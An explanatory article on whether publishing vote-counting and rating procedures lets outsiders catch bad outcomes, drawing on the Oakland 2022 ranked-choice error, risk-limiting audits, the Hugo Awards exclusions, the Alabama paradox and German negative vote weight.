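# Whether Publishing an Aggregation Procedure Lets Communities Catch Bad Outcomes

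## What does publishing an aggregation procedure promise?

An aggregation procedure is a rule that combines many people's votes, ratings or judgements into one collective result. The most familiar kind is an election count, in which officials tally ballots and announce a winner. In Community Notes, on the social network X, volunteers rate short corrective notes written by other volunteers, and a formula determines from the ratings which notes everyone sees. Some companies that build AI models have asked the public how a model should behave and condensed the answers into a set of rules for it.

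People who run aggregation procedures often publish them, and often present publication as a form of accountability. Their reasoning is that if anyone can see how a result came about, anyone can spot when it has gone wrong, and those in charge will have to fix it. How much of this is true depends partly on what they publish, but much more on what happens afterwards.

### What there is to publish

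"Publishing the procedure" can mean releasing any of four things:

- the rule in words, such as a statute under which the candidate with the most votes wins;
- the code, meaning the software that applies the rule;
- the inputs, meaning the ballots, ratings or survey answers, usually without names;
- the outputs, meaning the winner, the scores or the finished list of rules.

An organization can publish its rule, code, inputs or results without publishing the rest. An election office can post the statute and the totals but keep the ballots locked away, and a company can release its code and none of its data. An outsider who has the rule, the inputs and the announced result can attempt a recomputation, which means running the published rule on the published inputs to see whether the announced result follows. If only the code is public, outsiders can run it only on invented data.

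Code attracts the most attention, perhaps more than it deserves. In *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability of artificial intelligence*, Hauer, Krafft and Zweig (2023) call it an important misunderstanding to think that access to source code is either necessary or sufficient for understanding how a system behaves. Settings that shape the result are usually stored outside the code, so having the code is not sufficient. It is also mostly unnecessary, because an outsider can feed a system artificial inputs and observe the outputs. Their argument concerns software that learns from data, so it is somewhat weaker for a vote count, which is much simpler, but the point about settings still applies. If a rating system displays only items that score above a threshold, and the threshold is in a separate file, a reader who has all the code and ratings but not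 that file cannot reproduce the result.

### Accountability needs a forum

Much of the confusion about publication comes from leaving the word "accountability" vague. Many writers on algorithms have adopted the definition that the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). On his definition, a person or organisation (the actor) is accountable if it has to explain and defend what it did to somebody else (the forum), who can question it and judge its answers, and if it may suffer consequences as a result.

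A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman who exposes mismanagement usually cannot order anyone to stop it, but parliament can then press the minister, who can press the agency. Bovens still insists that some consequence be possible, because without it, he argues, there is only a "non-committal provision of information".

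Publication alone fails this test because it doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions about the procedure. Bovens considers open government a prerequisite for accountability because it may give a forum the information it needs, but he says it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum.

Bovens also separates accountability, which comes after a decision, from participation such as consultation, which feeds people's views into the decision beforehand. The two are easy to confuse with aggregation procedures because these are themselves a way of participating, but people can vote without being able to question whoever counted the votes.

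### From publication to remedy

For publication to end in a correction, several things have to happen in order:

1. Someone reads what is there.
2. They understand it.
3. They notice a bad outcome.
4. They can prove it.
5. Somebody with power over the procedure hears them.
6. They get a remedy, such as a corrected result or a changed rule.

Different people can carry out different steps. For example, a statistician may find the fault and a newspaper may publicize it. But the process stops if any step fails, so the overall chance of success can be low even when each step is likely to succeed. If each step succeeded four times in five, given that the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would succeed about one time in four.

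Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, find problems at both the early and final steps. In the early steps, transparency measures often lack a critical audience, because most citizens have neither the knowledge nor the resources to challenge an algorithmic decision. In the final steps, knowing about a harm may achieve nothing if no existing legal protection covers it. Better documentation cannot fix that, because hearing a complaint and granting a remedy require something like Bovens's forum.

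Disclosure can also work without anyone completing the sequence. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes chemical companies that had to disclose their toxic pollution and began to cut it before the press or the public reacted. Managers who expect scrutiny may behave better in advance, though presumably only as long as they believe somebody will look.

### Three ways for a result to go wrong

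Whether an outsider can catch a fault depends on the kind of fault. Suppose a school asks 100 parents whether to build a playground by the river, in the wood, or on the old car park. The published rule is that each parent has one vote and the site with the most votes wins. The car park wins, and many parents are unhappy.

One possibility is an execution error, a bad outcome that arises because someone applied a different rule from the published one, or applied the published rule wrongly. Say the wood received 41 votes, the car park 35 and the river 24, but the school secretary typed 41 as 14. Anyone with the ballots can find this mistake by recounting them. Hauer and colleagues have this kind of fault in mind when they write that disclosure lets outsiders check whether operators use a system as they describe it.

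Suppose instead that the secretary made no mistake. The river received 31 votes, the wood 29 and the car park 40. Sixty parents wanted somewhere green, but they split their votes between two green sites and lost. This is an emergent effect, meaning a bad outcome that a correctly applied rule produces because of the inputs or people's behaviour, and that is not stated in the rule's text. A recount would give the same result. To see the problem, a parent has to work out what the rule does when votes split this way. The parent then has to persuade others that the result shows a fault in the rule and not just that one side lost. Aula and Erkkilä make the same point about AI systems, arguing that a fully transparent algorithm can still produce problematic outcomes with particular data in a particular setting.

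The remaining kind of bad outcome comes from a corrupted input, meaning that the votes or ratings were manipulated, excluded or unrepresentative before the rule was applied. Suppose only 75 parents voted, 40 for the river, 20 for the car park and 15 for the wood, and a paving contractor then handed in 25 forms for the car park in the names of parents who had stayed at home. The car park wins by 45 to 40. Recomputing the count is worse than useless here because it confirms a false result. The evidence lies outside the published material, with the 25 parents who know they never filled in a form, but if the school has removed the names, they cannot tell which votes were cast as theirs.

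### Does seeing lead to correcting?

The optimistic view, that disclosure helps outsiders catch problems, is the oldest. The American lawyer Louis Brandeis wrote that sunlight is "the best of disinfectants", a line that *Archon Fung*, in the policy magazine CommonWealth Beacon, quoted nearly a century later. Much of American disclosure policy follows this idea. Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska, who study algorithms in journalism, define algorithmic transparency as disclosure meant to enable "monitoring, checking, criticism, or intervention by interested parties", as reported in *State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023). When the British government launched a standard in 2021 for describing the algorithms that public bodies use, it likewise said that outside scrutiny would help to catch unintended consequences early.

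Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford reject the inference from seeing to governing. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018) they list ten limits of transparency as an ideal. Several of them correspond closely to steps between publication and remedy:

- Exposure does nothing to an organisation that shame cannot hurt.
- An operator can bury the important page under reams of unimportant ones.
- A published version is a snapshot of a system that may have changed by next month.
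- Even the builders may not understand what they have built. Engineers with total access to an image-recognition system could not say exactly where its mislabelling of Black people came from.

Ananny and Crawford grant that access to code may be necessary for holding a system to account, but they deny that it is enough. They want investigators to examine the people, institutions and data around the software as well as the software itself. In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, a 2016 Data & Society essay, the researcher danah boyd argues more bluntly that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope" and that publishing complex code does very little for accountability.

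How strongly this objection counts against publishing an aggregation procedure depends on the procedure. Ananny and Crawford write about platforms in which software, data and users keep changing one another. A rating system with frequent updates and a shifting crowd of raters is much closer to those platforms than a show of hands in a village hall, where seeing the procedure comes close to knowing how it works. But the objection can apply to simple procedures too. The split vote over the playground involved a one-line rule and no software, yet a parent could not have found the problem by studying the rule alone, because it came from the rule and the ballots together.

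In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil ask when disclosure changes what people do. They compared eighteen policies, fifteen American and three international, that require organisations to publish specific facts. Some failed and others clearly succeeded. The successful policies gave people facts they wanted at a time and place where they could act on them, so people used the facts in decisions they were already making. The book's best-known example is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to post a hygiene grade from A to C in the window since 1998. Other places put inspection results in an online database, which few diners will check before choosing where to eat. Early research in Los Angeles found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. It also linked the policy to fewer hospital admissions for food-related illness,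 though admissions can fall for many reasons.

Fung and colleagues describe an "action cycle" in which an organisation discloses information, users take it in and change what they do, and the organisation notices and changes in response. They distinguish having an effect from being effective. For example, shoppers who read a nutrition label and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat have responded to the label without improving their heart health.

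The theory fits aggregation procedures imperfectly. Diners can avoid a restaurant with a C grade, but voters who distrust a count can't choose another one. This removes most of the market pressure and leaves political pressure, which Fung and colleagues illustrate with community groups that used mortgage-lending data to press banks. Their theory also suggests that most of the scrutiny will come from losing candidates, party lawyers and reporters, because they are among the few people who routinely make decisions that a file of ballots would improve. Such intermediaries can be a great help, but they may not share the agendas of the people they claim to represent, as Weil and colleagues warn.

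### How much has anyone measured?

All three positions make claims about what happens after disclosure, and for algorithms there is little evidence to settle them. Valderrama and colleagues did their review for the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes open government. They started with some 6,000 distinct titles from academic databases, added web searches and followed citations, and kept 41 documents from 2015 to 2022, mostly on the public sector. Few of these measured effects. Most dealt with how to make an algorithm transparent or how transparent it already was, and the evidence on results came mainly from case studies and experiments with hypothetical scenarios.

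The experiments also tended to measure trust. In one, 897 Dutch participants read about a refused visa or a welfare-fraud search, and they found the algorithm more trustworthy when its decision was explained. In another, 200 people used a model to help them judge whether film reviews were positive. Showing them the model's confidence, or the words it had relied on, lowered their trust, mainly when the model was right, and they made more mistakes. Neither result shows whether anyone would catch a bad outcome. Higher trust could even make that less likely, if people who trust a procedure check it less.

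The review's closest example of a measured correction came from outside government and involved no published procedure. In the Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' commercial face-analysis systems and found that they systematically misclassified darker-skinned women. About a year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested again. All three companies had released new versions, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while two companies that the original audit had left out did much worse. This suggests that testing a system from outside and publicising its failures can lead to improvements without any disclosure by the operator, though Valderrama and colleagues note that it does not prove the audit caused the improvement.

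There is much more research on government transparency in general. *25 Years of Transparency Research* drew on 187 studies published between 1990 and 2015. Some of the later work on algorithms classifies transparency instruments, including the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), which proposes a new scheme. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines one city's public register of the algorithms it uses and finds that such registers clearly need more work before they provide enough transparency to support accountability. It also notes that a register may help a government's own staff keep track of which algorithms they are running.

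## What must be published for outsiders to check a count?

In November 2022, Alameda County, California, certified the wrong winner in the District 4 race for Oakland's school board. Voters had elected Mike Hutchinson. The counting rule was public and sound, but a wrong setting in the counting software changed the result. Outsiders found the mistake because they could get an electronic copy of the ballots. McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, calls it the first documented case of a processing error producing the wrong winner in an American ranked-choice election.

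### One wrong setting in Oakland

Oakland uses ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. Officials eliminate the last-place candidate, transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice, and repeat this until someone has a majority. The other candidates on the ballot were Pecolia Manigo and Nick Resnick.

Some voters leave the first column blank or write in someone ineligible. Under Oakland's charter, such a ballot moves at once to the voter's next choice. Alameda County had set up its software that way for years, according to an Election Law Blog post by a member of FairVote, a group that campaigns for ranked-choice voting. For 2022, the registrar's office, which runs the county's elections, chose a setting that kept these ballots out of the first round. *Ranked-Choice Voting Tally*, the office's slides about the mistake, reports 235 such ballots in a race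 with about 26,000 voters.

FairVote worked out the consequences:

1. In the first round Hutchinson was 29 votes behind Manigo. That put him last, so the software eliminated him.
2. Manigo picked up most of his support but narrowly lost the final round to Resnick.
3. With the correct setting, Hutchinson would have had 80 more votes in the first round and Manigo 14 more. He would have been 37 votes ahead of her.
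4. Manigo would then have gone out, and enough of her supporters preferred Hutchinson to Resnick for him to win.

The mathematician David McCune recounted the race separately. He found a first gap of 41 votes, not 29, but the same corrected lead of 37. The table uses his totals, with the certified final round from RCVis' *Oakland 2022 District 4 School Director*, a page that shows the count round by round.

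| | Wrong setting | Correct setting |
|---|---|---|
| Resnick, first round | 9,954 | 10,015 |
| Manigo, first round | 8,153 | 8,190 |
| Hutchinson, first round | 8,112 | 8,227 |
| Eliminated | Hutchinson | Manigo |
| Final round | Resnick 12,281, Manigo 11,645 | Hutchinson 12,421, Resnick 12,165 |

Reading the charter could not have revealed this execution error, because the charter was correct. Reading the software's source code probably wouldn't have revealed it either, because the software offered both ways of handling a blank first choice and the office had picked the wrong one. Sean Dugar of the California Ranked Choice Voting Coalition, another campaign group, described the error as "simply a button that was left checked".

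### Who found it, and when

FairVote and Dugar's coalition used the cast vote record, an anonymous electronic record of how each ballot was marked, to find the error. FairVote ran the record through its own counting software and got a different winner. Alameda Post's *County Supervisors Tighten Election Procedures* explains that the county released these records only on request and only after certifying the results.

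Because of that delay, the registrar had to correct an official result. The county certified Resnick's victory on 8 December and admitted the mistake on 28 December, according to Oakland North's *‘Guess what I just found out — I won the election’* (2023). The registrar had confirmed the error less than a week after the two groups alerted him. Resnick's lawyer argued that the registrar had no legal authority to count again after certification, and Resnick took office on 9 January. Hutchinson had already gone to court, where a judge ordered officials to unseal the ballots. Resnick resigned on 21 February, and the judge declared Hutchinson the winner on 6 March, nearly four months after the election, according to Ballotpedia's *Nick Resnick*.

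Much of this could have been avoided if Alameda County had followed the charters of Oakland, Berkeley and San Leandro, which already required it to release cast vote records as early as possible during the count. San Francisco, which uses the same equipment, posts them throughout the count. In October 2024, Alameda County's elected supervisors ordered the registrar to release the records before certification.

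A dispute over file formats followed. California's secretary of state had told counties to release cast vote records only as PDFs, so anyone wanting to repeat the Oakland check would have had to extract tens of thousands of rankings from pages laid out for printing. Government Technology's *Alameda County Settles Rift Over Voting Data, but Questions Remain* reports that the registrar agreed in November 2024 to provide a machine-readable file. The state's objection had some merit, because in a precinct with fewer than ten voters, a list of ballots can reveal how somebody voted even without names. The registrar had feared prosecution for breaching the secrecy of the vote.

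The rule also has to be complete. "Ranked-choice voting" does not specify what to do with a ballot that gives two candidates the same rank. Alameda ignores that rank and everything below it, while Minneapolis skips the tied rank and counts the ones below. McCune found that this choice mattered in a 2021 council election in Portland, Maine. Under Portland's rules, which match Alameda's, the software count had Roberto Rodriguez and Brandon Mazer tied at 8,529 votes each, and Rodriguez won after a hand recount. Under the Minneapolis rules, the software would have put Mazer ahead by 8,552 to 8,539 on the same ballots. An outsider who knew only that Portland used ranked-choice voting could have applied the Minneapolis rules without error and got the wrong winner.

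### When totals are enough

New York City made a much larger mistake in 2021 and withdrew the results within hours. On 29 June the city's Board of Elections published a preliminary ranked-choice count for the Democratic primary for mayor. It included about 940,000 votes, but the board had reported about 800,000 on election night a week earlier. The campaign of Eric Adams, the leading candidate, publicly asked where the more than 100,000 extra votes had come from. That evening the board took the results down and said staff had left some 135,000 test ballots in the system. It published a corrected count the next day, with Adams still ahead.

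The campaign could catch this error without the individual ballots or special software because it had two totals that should have roughly matched and a reason to compare them. Because the board had labelled the count preliminary, it could replace the figures without going to court.

Luck also played a part, because the error was very large. If staff had left in 135 test ballots, the total would have looked normal. In Oakland, 235 ballots out of 26,000 changed the winner, and nobody seems to have noticed anything odd in the announced totals.

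The New York mistake was in the input, so rerunning the count would have produced the same wrong result. It was discovered through a separate record of how many votes there should have been.

### What the Hugo statistics revealed

The constitution of the Hugo Awards, among the best-known prizes in science fiction, requires administrators to publish this kind of separate record. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention nominate works and people, and the most successful nominees go on to a final ballot. The administrators must publish nomination statistics within 90 days of the convention, including figures for nominees who just missed the final ballot.

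The 2023 convention took place in Chengdu, China, in October. The administrators published the statistics on 20 January 2024, about as late as the rules allowed, and fans quickly saw that several popular nominees were missing from the final ballot. R. F. Kuang's novel *Babel* had easily enough nominations to qualify, but the administrators had marked it "not eligible" without giving a reason. They had done the same to the fan writer Paul Weimer, the novelist Xiran Jay Zhao and an episode of the television series *The Sandman*. Fans also noticed that in some categories the numbers dropped steeply between the leading nominees and everyone else, unlike anything in earlier years.

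The statistics therefore showed that somebody had removed nominees before the final vote, but not why. When fans asked, the head administrator, Dave McCarty, replied only that his team had followed the rules.

The explanation came from internal emails that Diane Lacey, who had worked on the awards, leaked to Chris Barkley and Jason Sanford, two writers in the science fiction community. They published a report on the emails in February 2024. In the emails, McCarty asked colleagues to look for anything politically sensitive in China, and they compiled notes on nominees' work and public comments. The notes on Weimer mentioned a trip to Tibet, although he had been to Nepal. Lacey also said that the team had thrown out an unknown number of ballots that seemed to follow a recommended list in a Chinese publication. Outsiders could not have established this from the statistics, because the administrators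 had compiled them from the remaining ballots.

The publication rule still helped. Without it, fans would have had a final ballot with some surprising absences and no evidence that anything was wrong. The statistics gave them specific names and numbers to ask about, and the public row that followed probably helped persuade Lacey to come forward.

### Checking a count without trusting the software

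The voting system itself produces the cast vote records. If a scanner misreads ballots, or somebody tampers with its software, the records will contain the same errors as the result, and a recount from them would reproduce the wrong outcome.

In 2006 Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposed a standard for voting systems called software independence. A system meets it if an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Some evidence outside the software must be able to expose a wrong result, so nobody has to prove that the software is free of faults. They called a system strongly software-independent if officials could also correct the result without holding the election again.

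Paper ballots are the usual way to meet the standard. A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in memory fails it, because there is nothing to check the memory against after the election. A machine that prints each vote can pass, as long as enough voters check the printout. Some systems, such as Swiss internet voting, rely on cryptographic proofs instead. The American federal guidelines for new voting machines now include software independence, and Louisiana is the only state still using electronic machines with no paper trail, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, an explainer updated in September 2026.

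Software independence only makes detection possible; somebody still has to check the paper ballots, and counting all of them by hand after every election is expensive. A risk-limiting audit reduces the work by checking a random sample of ballots, while keeping the chance of letting a wrong result stand below a fixed maximum, called the risk limit. If the sample doesn't provide strong enough evidence that the announced winner won, the audit checks more ballots, up to a full hand count if necessary.

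Suppose there are two candidates, and officials report that the winner got 55% of the vote. The auditors set a risk limit of 5% and use BRAVO, a method by Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates. They draw ballots at random and keep a running score:

1. The score starts at 1.
2. For each ballot for the reported winner, they multiply it by 1.1, which is 0.55 divided by 0.5.
3. For each ballot for the loser, they multiply it by 0.9, which is 0.45 divided by 0.5.
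4. If the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit, they stop and confirm the result.
5. If it still hasn't got there when they decide to stop sampling, they count every ballot by hand.

Each multiplier is the probability of drawing such a ballot if the report is accurate, divided by the probability of drawing it in a tie. If the report is accurate, 100 ballots will contain about 55 for the winner and 45 for the loser, and the score will grow by a factor of 1.1⁵⁵ × 0.9⁴⁵, or about 1.65. Six hundred ballots will multiply the score by that factor six times, bringing it to about 20, so the audit needs roughly 600 ballots on average.

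Suppose the election was really a tie. Each ballot is then equally likely to raise or lower the score by a tenth, so on average the score doesn't change. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long the game lasts. If the reported winner actually lost, the score is even less likely to climb that high. The 5% limit comes from this one in 20 chance, and it applies whether the result is wrong because of a bug, a careless clerk or a hacker.

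The risk limit is the chance that the audit will miss a wrong result, if there is one. People often misread it as the chance that the result is wrong. Even the California Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audits* page describes a confirmed result as "95% likely to be accurate".

The number of ballots auditors must check depends heavily on the margin and hardly at all on the size of the electorate. The same method needs about 150 ballots on average when the winner's reported share is 60%, and about 15,000 when it is 51%. Auditors need far fewer in a close race if the system lets them match each paper ballot with its cast vote record, because checking whether the machine read a ballot correctly reveals more than the vote alone.

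Outsiders can watch most of the audit. In California, members of the public take turns rolling ten-sided dice, and the numbers determine which ballots the software selects. This prevents officials from choosing ballots they know were counted correctly.

### Would an audit have caught the Oakland error?

Alameda County did not run a risk-limiting audit in November 2022. California counties could choose between that and a traditional check, in which officials hand-count the votes in 1% of precincts. The secretary of state's page lists only Orange and Shasta counties as having chosen a risk-limiting audit. A hand count of a few precincts can show that scanners read the marks correctly. Oakland's scanners apparently did, and the fault came later, in how the software selected which marks to count in the first round.

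A badly designed risk-limiting audit could also have missed the error. An obvious shortcut would be to treat the final round as a two-candidate race and test only whether Resnick beat Manigo. By McCune's count, voters preferred him to her by 12,352 to 11,753, so the audit would very likely have confirmed the wrong winner without checking whether Hutchinson should have been in the final round.

In a ranked-choice race, auditors have to rule out every order of elimination that would elect someone other than the announced winner. *RAIRE* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2019) gave the first practical method. It reduces the count to a set of simple claims, such as "Manigo has more first choices than Hutchinson", which together imply the announced result. Auditors can then test each claim on paper ballots as if it were a two-candidate election.

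San Francisco tried this in 2019 on postal ballots from its district attorney election, as Blom, Conway and colleagues (2020) describe in *You can do RLAs for IRV*. (IRV, instant-runoff voting, is another name for ranked-choice voting.) The four candidates could have been eliminated in 24 orders, 18 of which would have changed the winner among those ballots. Eleven claims, if true, ruled out all 18. The auditors tested the claims with 200 ballots in under an hour, not counting the time to fetch the paper. The trial left out votes cast in person, so it did not check who had won the election. The candidate who led on postal ballots lost overall.

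Before anyone examined the paper ballots, the San Francisco team also counted the cast vote records with separate software to check that the result matched the announced winner. An ordinary two-candidate audit hardly needs this step. FairVote later did the same in Oakland. If Alameda had done this with software that followed the charter, the count would have shown Hutchinson as the winner and the audit would have stopped at that step.

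Even without that step, a proper audit of the paper ballots would probably have caught the error. To confirm Resnick's win, the auditors would have had to show either that Manigo was not last in the first round or that Resnick beat Hutchinson head to head. Neither was true, so the audit would have had at least a 95% chance of ending in a full hand count, provided the people reading the ballots treated blank first choices as the charter required.

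An audit would have taken a lot of work, though, because Hutchinson's correct lead over Manigo was only 37 votes out of more than 16,000. Confirming a lead that small with BRAVO would take more than a million draws, which in practice means counting every ballot. Comparing ballots with their records would be more efficient, and researchers are still simplifying such comparisons. *Doing More With Less* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit that considers only whether each record matches its paper ballot, not how an error would affect the count. This simplification extends the technique to more voting rules.

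### Where these audits happen

Seven American states require risk-limiting audits: Colorado, Georgia, Maryland, Nevada, Rhode Island, Texas and Virginia. Another nine allow them, run pilots or conduct them without a statute, according to Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits Required* (2026). One of the nine, Connecticut, will require them from 2027. Traditional audits remain far more common, with 36 states requiring them as of August 2026.

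Colorado held the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017, and Maryland passed a requirement for these audits in 2025. Texas began its first mandatory audit in November 2026, after five years of pilots. It included the Senate race, which the Democrat James Talarico won by about 12 percentage points (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). By the arithmetic above, auditing a two-candidate race with that margin would take only about 400 ballots on average at a 5% risk limit, even with millions of votes cast, so the results that are easiest to confirm are those that few people seriously doubt.

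### What each published item can expose

The cases suggest quite different uses for the things an organiser might publish.

| Published item | Execution error | Emergent effect | Corrupted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in words | Not alone, but every check needs it | Sometimes, if a reader works through examples | No |
| Code | Only if the fault is in the code | Sometimes, with invented votes | No |
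| Settings | Yes, if someone compares them with the rule | Sometimes, together with the code | No |
| Totals | Large errors only | Rarely | Yes, if a separate total disagrees |
| Individual ballots, without names | Yes, by recomputation | Yes | Rarely, through odd patterns |
| Paper ballots, sampled in public | Yes, including misread ballots | No | Only if the electronic records differ from the paper |
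| List of exclusions | No | No | Yes, if the list is complete |

If an organiser could publish only one thing besides the rule, the best choice would usually be the individual ballots in a machine-readable file. Outsiders can use them to find execution errors directly and to study emergent effects in a real election. McCune used Oakland's ballots to show that voters preferred Hutchinson to Resnick, Resnick to Manigo, and Manigo to Hutchinson, so each candidate would have lost to one of the others head to head.

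To detect corrupted inputs, outsiders need different evidence, about who took part and whom the organisers turned away. American election offices generally keep a public record of who voted, but not how they voted, and officials in some places compare the number of people on it with the number of ballots. That comparison would reveal ballot-box stuffing if nobody had added names to the record to match. It would not reveal votes like the paving contractor's, cast in the names of people who had stayed at home, though one of those people could discover the fraud by checking the record.

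## Can a reader tell from a voting rule what it will do?

Recounts and audits cannot reveal an emergent effect, such as the split vote over the playground. A reader could in principle find such effects in advance by trying examples, but people have missed serious ones for years or decades while the rule was public.

### How a larger House could cost Alabama a seat

American states get seats in the House of Representatives in proportion to their populations, which never divide evenly into whole seats. In 1852 Congress adopted Hamilton's method, also called the largest-remainder method:

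1. Divide the national population by the number of seats, to find the number of people per seat.
2. Divide each state's population by that figure, to find its exact share of the seats.
3. Give each state the whole-number part of its share.
4. Give the leftover seats, one each, to the states with the largest fractions.

In an example from the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy (2020), four states have exact shares of 4.31, 5.58, 1.67 and 8.44 in a 20-seat chamber. Each state first gets the whole number in its share, which fills 18 seats, and the last two seats go to the states with the largest fractions, .67 and .58.

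After the 1880 census, C. W. Seaton, chief clerk of the Census Office, calculated how many seats each state would get for every House size from 275 to 350. Alabama would get eight seats in a House of 299 but only seven in a House of 300, a result that became known as the Alabama paradox. With the same change, Illinois would go from 18 to 19 and Texas from 9 to 10, according to a table in Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Hamilton Method*.

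Three invented states are enough to reproduce it:

| State | Population | Share of 10 seats | Seats | Share of 11 seats | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 million | 4.29 | 4 | 4.71 | 5 |
| B | 6 million | 4.29 | 4 | 4.71 | 5 |
| C | 2 million | 1.43 | 2 | 1.57 | 1 |

Going from 10 seats to 11 raises every state's share by 10%, which adds 0.43 to the shares of the large states, A and B, but only 0.14 to the share of the small state, C. A and B now have the largest fractions, so they get the two leftover seats, and C loses the leftover seat it had when there were 10.

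Seaton found the paradox before Alabama lost a seat to it. According to Brian Lins's online account, Congress chose a House of 325 seats, a size at which Hamilton's method and a rival method gave the same allocation. The paradox reappeared in the Census Bureau's tables in 1901, and Congress stopped using Hamilton's method about a decade later. Michael Caulfield of Gannon University notes that the method still has defenders.

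### Losing a seat by winning votes

Under German electoral law, for about half a century, a party could lose a seat in parliament because more people voted for it. Germans call this negative vote weight.

Each German voter has two votes. In 2005, the first vote helped choose a local member of parliament in one of 299 constituencies, and the second went to a party. Lübbert (2009), in *Negative Stimmgewichte und die Reform des Bundestags-Wahlrechts*, a briefing by the parliament's research service, explains how officials turned these votes into seats:

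1. They divided 598 seats among the parties according to second votes nationwide.
2. They divided each party's seats among its lists in the different states, according to where its second votes came from.
3. In each state, the party's constituency winners took its seats first, and candidates from its list filled the rest.
4. If a party had more constituency winners in a state than seats there, it kept the extra ones, called overhang seats, and parliament grew.

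Suppose a party is entitled to 10 seats nationally, 4 in the east and 6 in the west, but wins 5 constituencies in the east. It keeps all five, so it has 11 seats in total. If it had received slightly fewer second votes in the east, its national entitlement could have stayed at 10 while the split changed to 3 and 7. It would still have its five constituency seats in the east, but it would have seven in the west, for a total of 12.

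This two-stage allocation dates from 1957. Lübbert writes that specialists found negative vote weight after many elections and repeatedly criticised it. Pappi and Herrmann (2010), in *Überhangmandate ohne negatives Stimmgewicht*, cite a 1994 article on the effect by the constitutional lawyer Hans Meyer. Few other people took notice, probably because the argument always concerned a hypothetical election in which some party had received a few thousand fewer votes.

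In September 2005, a candidate in one Dresden constituency died shortly before the general election, so people there voted two weeks after everyone else, knowing the results from the rest of the country. Martin Fehndrich published a calculation on the website wahlrecht.de showing that the centre-right CDU would lose a seat in another state, North Rhine-Westphalia, if it won 42,000 or more second votes in Dresden. The CDU had won about 50,000 there in the previous election.

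CDU supporters therefore heard that they could help the CDU by giving their second vote to another party. The CDU's candidate won the constituency with 57,931 first votes, while the party received only 38,208 second votes. Some Germans always split their votes, but a gap this large suggests that many people followed the advice. According to Der Spiegel's *Der Charme des Partykillers* (2008), the party would have lost a seat if it had received another 3,387 second votes.

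Fehndrich and Wilko Zicht took the matter to the Federal Constitutional Court, and Meyer supported their complaint. Kistenfeger (2008), in *Deutschland sucht ein neues Wahlrecht*, describes the two as maths enthusiasts who knew electoral law. Zicht was a mobile-phone technician with an unfinished law degree whose hobby was electoral law. The court had briefly mentioned negative vote weight in a 1997 judgment but let the law stand.

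This time the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the effect was unconstitutional, for reasons given in its press release *Provisions of the Federal Electoral Act ...* (2008). It held that votes were not equal if some of them harmed the party they were meant to help. The judges also found that voters could not recognise whether their vote would help their party or defeat one of its candidates, and they called the allocation rules "virtually indecipherable for voters". The effect appeared in Hamburg as well as Dresden. The centre-left SPD would have gained a seat in Hamburg if it had received about 19,500 fewer second votes there.

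The court let the 2005 result stand and gave parliament until 30 June 2011 to change the law. Parliament missed the deadline by several months, and the replacement had the same fault because it made the number of seats in each state depend on turnout. In October 2011, before the new law took effect, the campaign group Mehr Demokratie (2011) applied it to the Dresden case. If 5,000 CDU voters there had stayed at home, Saxony would have lost a seat to Berlin, where the CDU would have won it, giving the party 178 seats nationally instead of 177.

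The court struck down this law too, in July 2012, after a challenge by the SPD, the Greens and more than 3,000 citizens (DW, *Top court voids electoral law*). In 2013 parliament passed a law that gave other parties extra seats to offset overhang seats. Mehr Demokratie (2014) found that this law did not completely remove negative vote weight either, and calculated that it would have enlarged the parliament elected in 2009 from 622 members to 671. In July 2024 the court found part of a later reform, meant to shrink parliament again, unconstitutional for an unrelated reason (The Swiss Times, *German electoral law reform partly unconstitutional*, 2024).

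### What the Alaska ballots revealed

Negative vote weight violates monotonicity, the principle that extra support should never make a candidate or party do worse. Ranked-choice voting can violate it too. A candidate who gains supporters may take them from a weak rival, who is then eliminated early, leaving her to face a stronger rival who could beat her.

Alaska used ranked-choice voting for the first time on 16 August 2022, in a special election for its seat in the US House. Nick Begich, a Republican, came last in the first round. After his votes went to his supporters' next choices, the Democrat Mary Peltola beat Sarah Palin, the other Republican, by 91,266 votes to 86,026.

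*A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) uses the cast vote records the state published to test what would have happened if some people had voted differently or not voted. In one scenario, 6,000 people who had voted only for Palin decide they prefer Peltola, and rank her first and Palin second. In another, 6,000 people who had ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last don't vote.

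| | Actual votes | 6,000 switch to Peltola | 6,000 stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola, first round | 75,799 | 81,799 | 75,799 |
| Palin, first round | 58,973 | 52,973 | 52,973 |
| Begich, first round | 53,810 | 53,810 | 53,810 |
| Eliminated | Begich | Palin | Palin |
| Final round | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 | Begich 87,859, Peltola 85,451 | Begich 81,859, Peltola 79,451 |

Peltola would have lost the election if she had persuaded another 6,000 voters to support her. In another scenario, the voters who liked her least would have kept her out by staying home.

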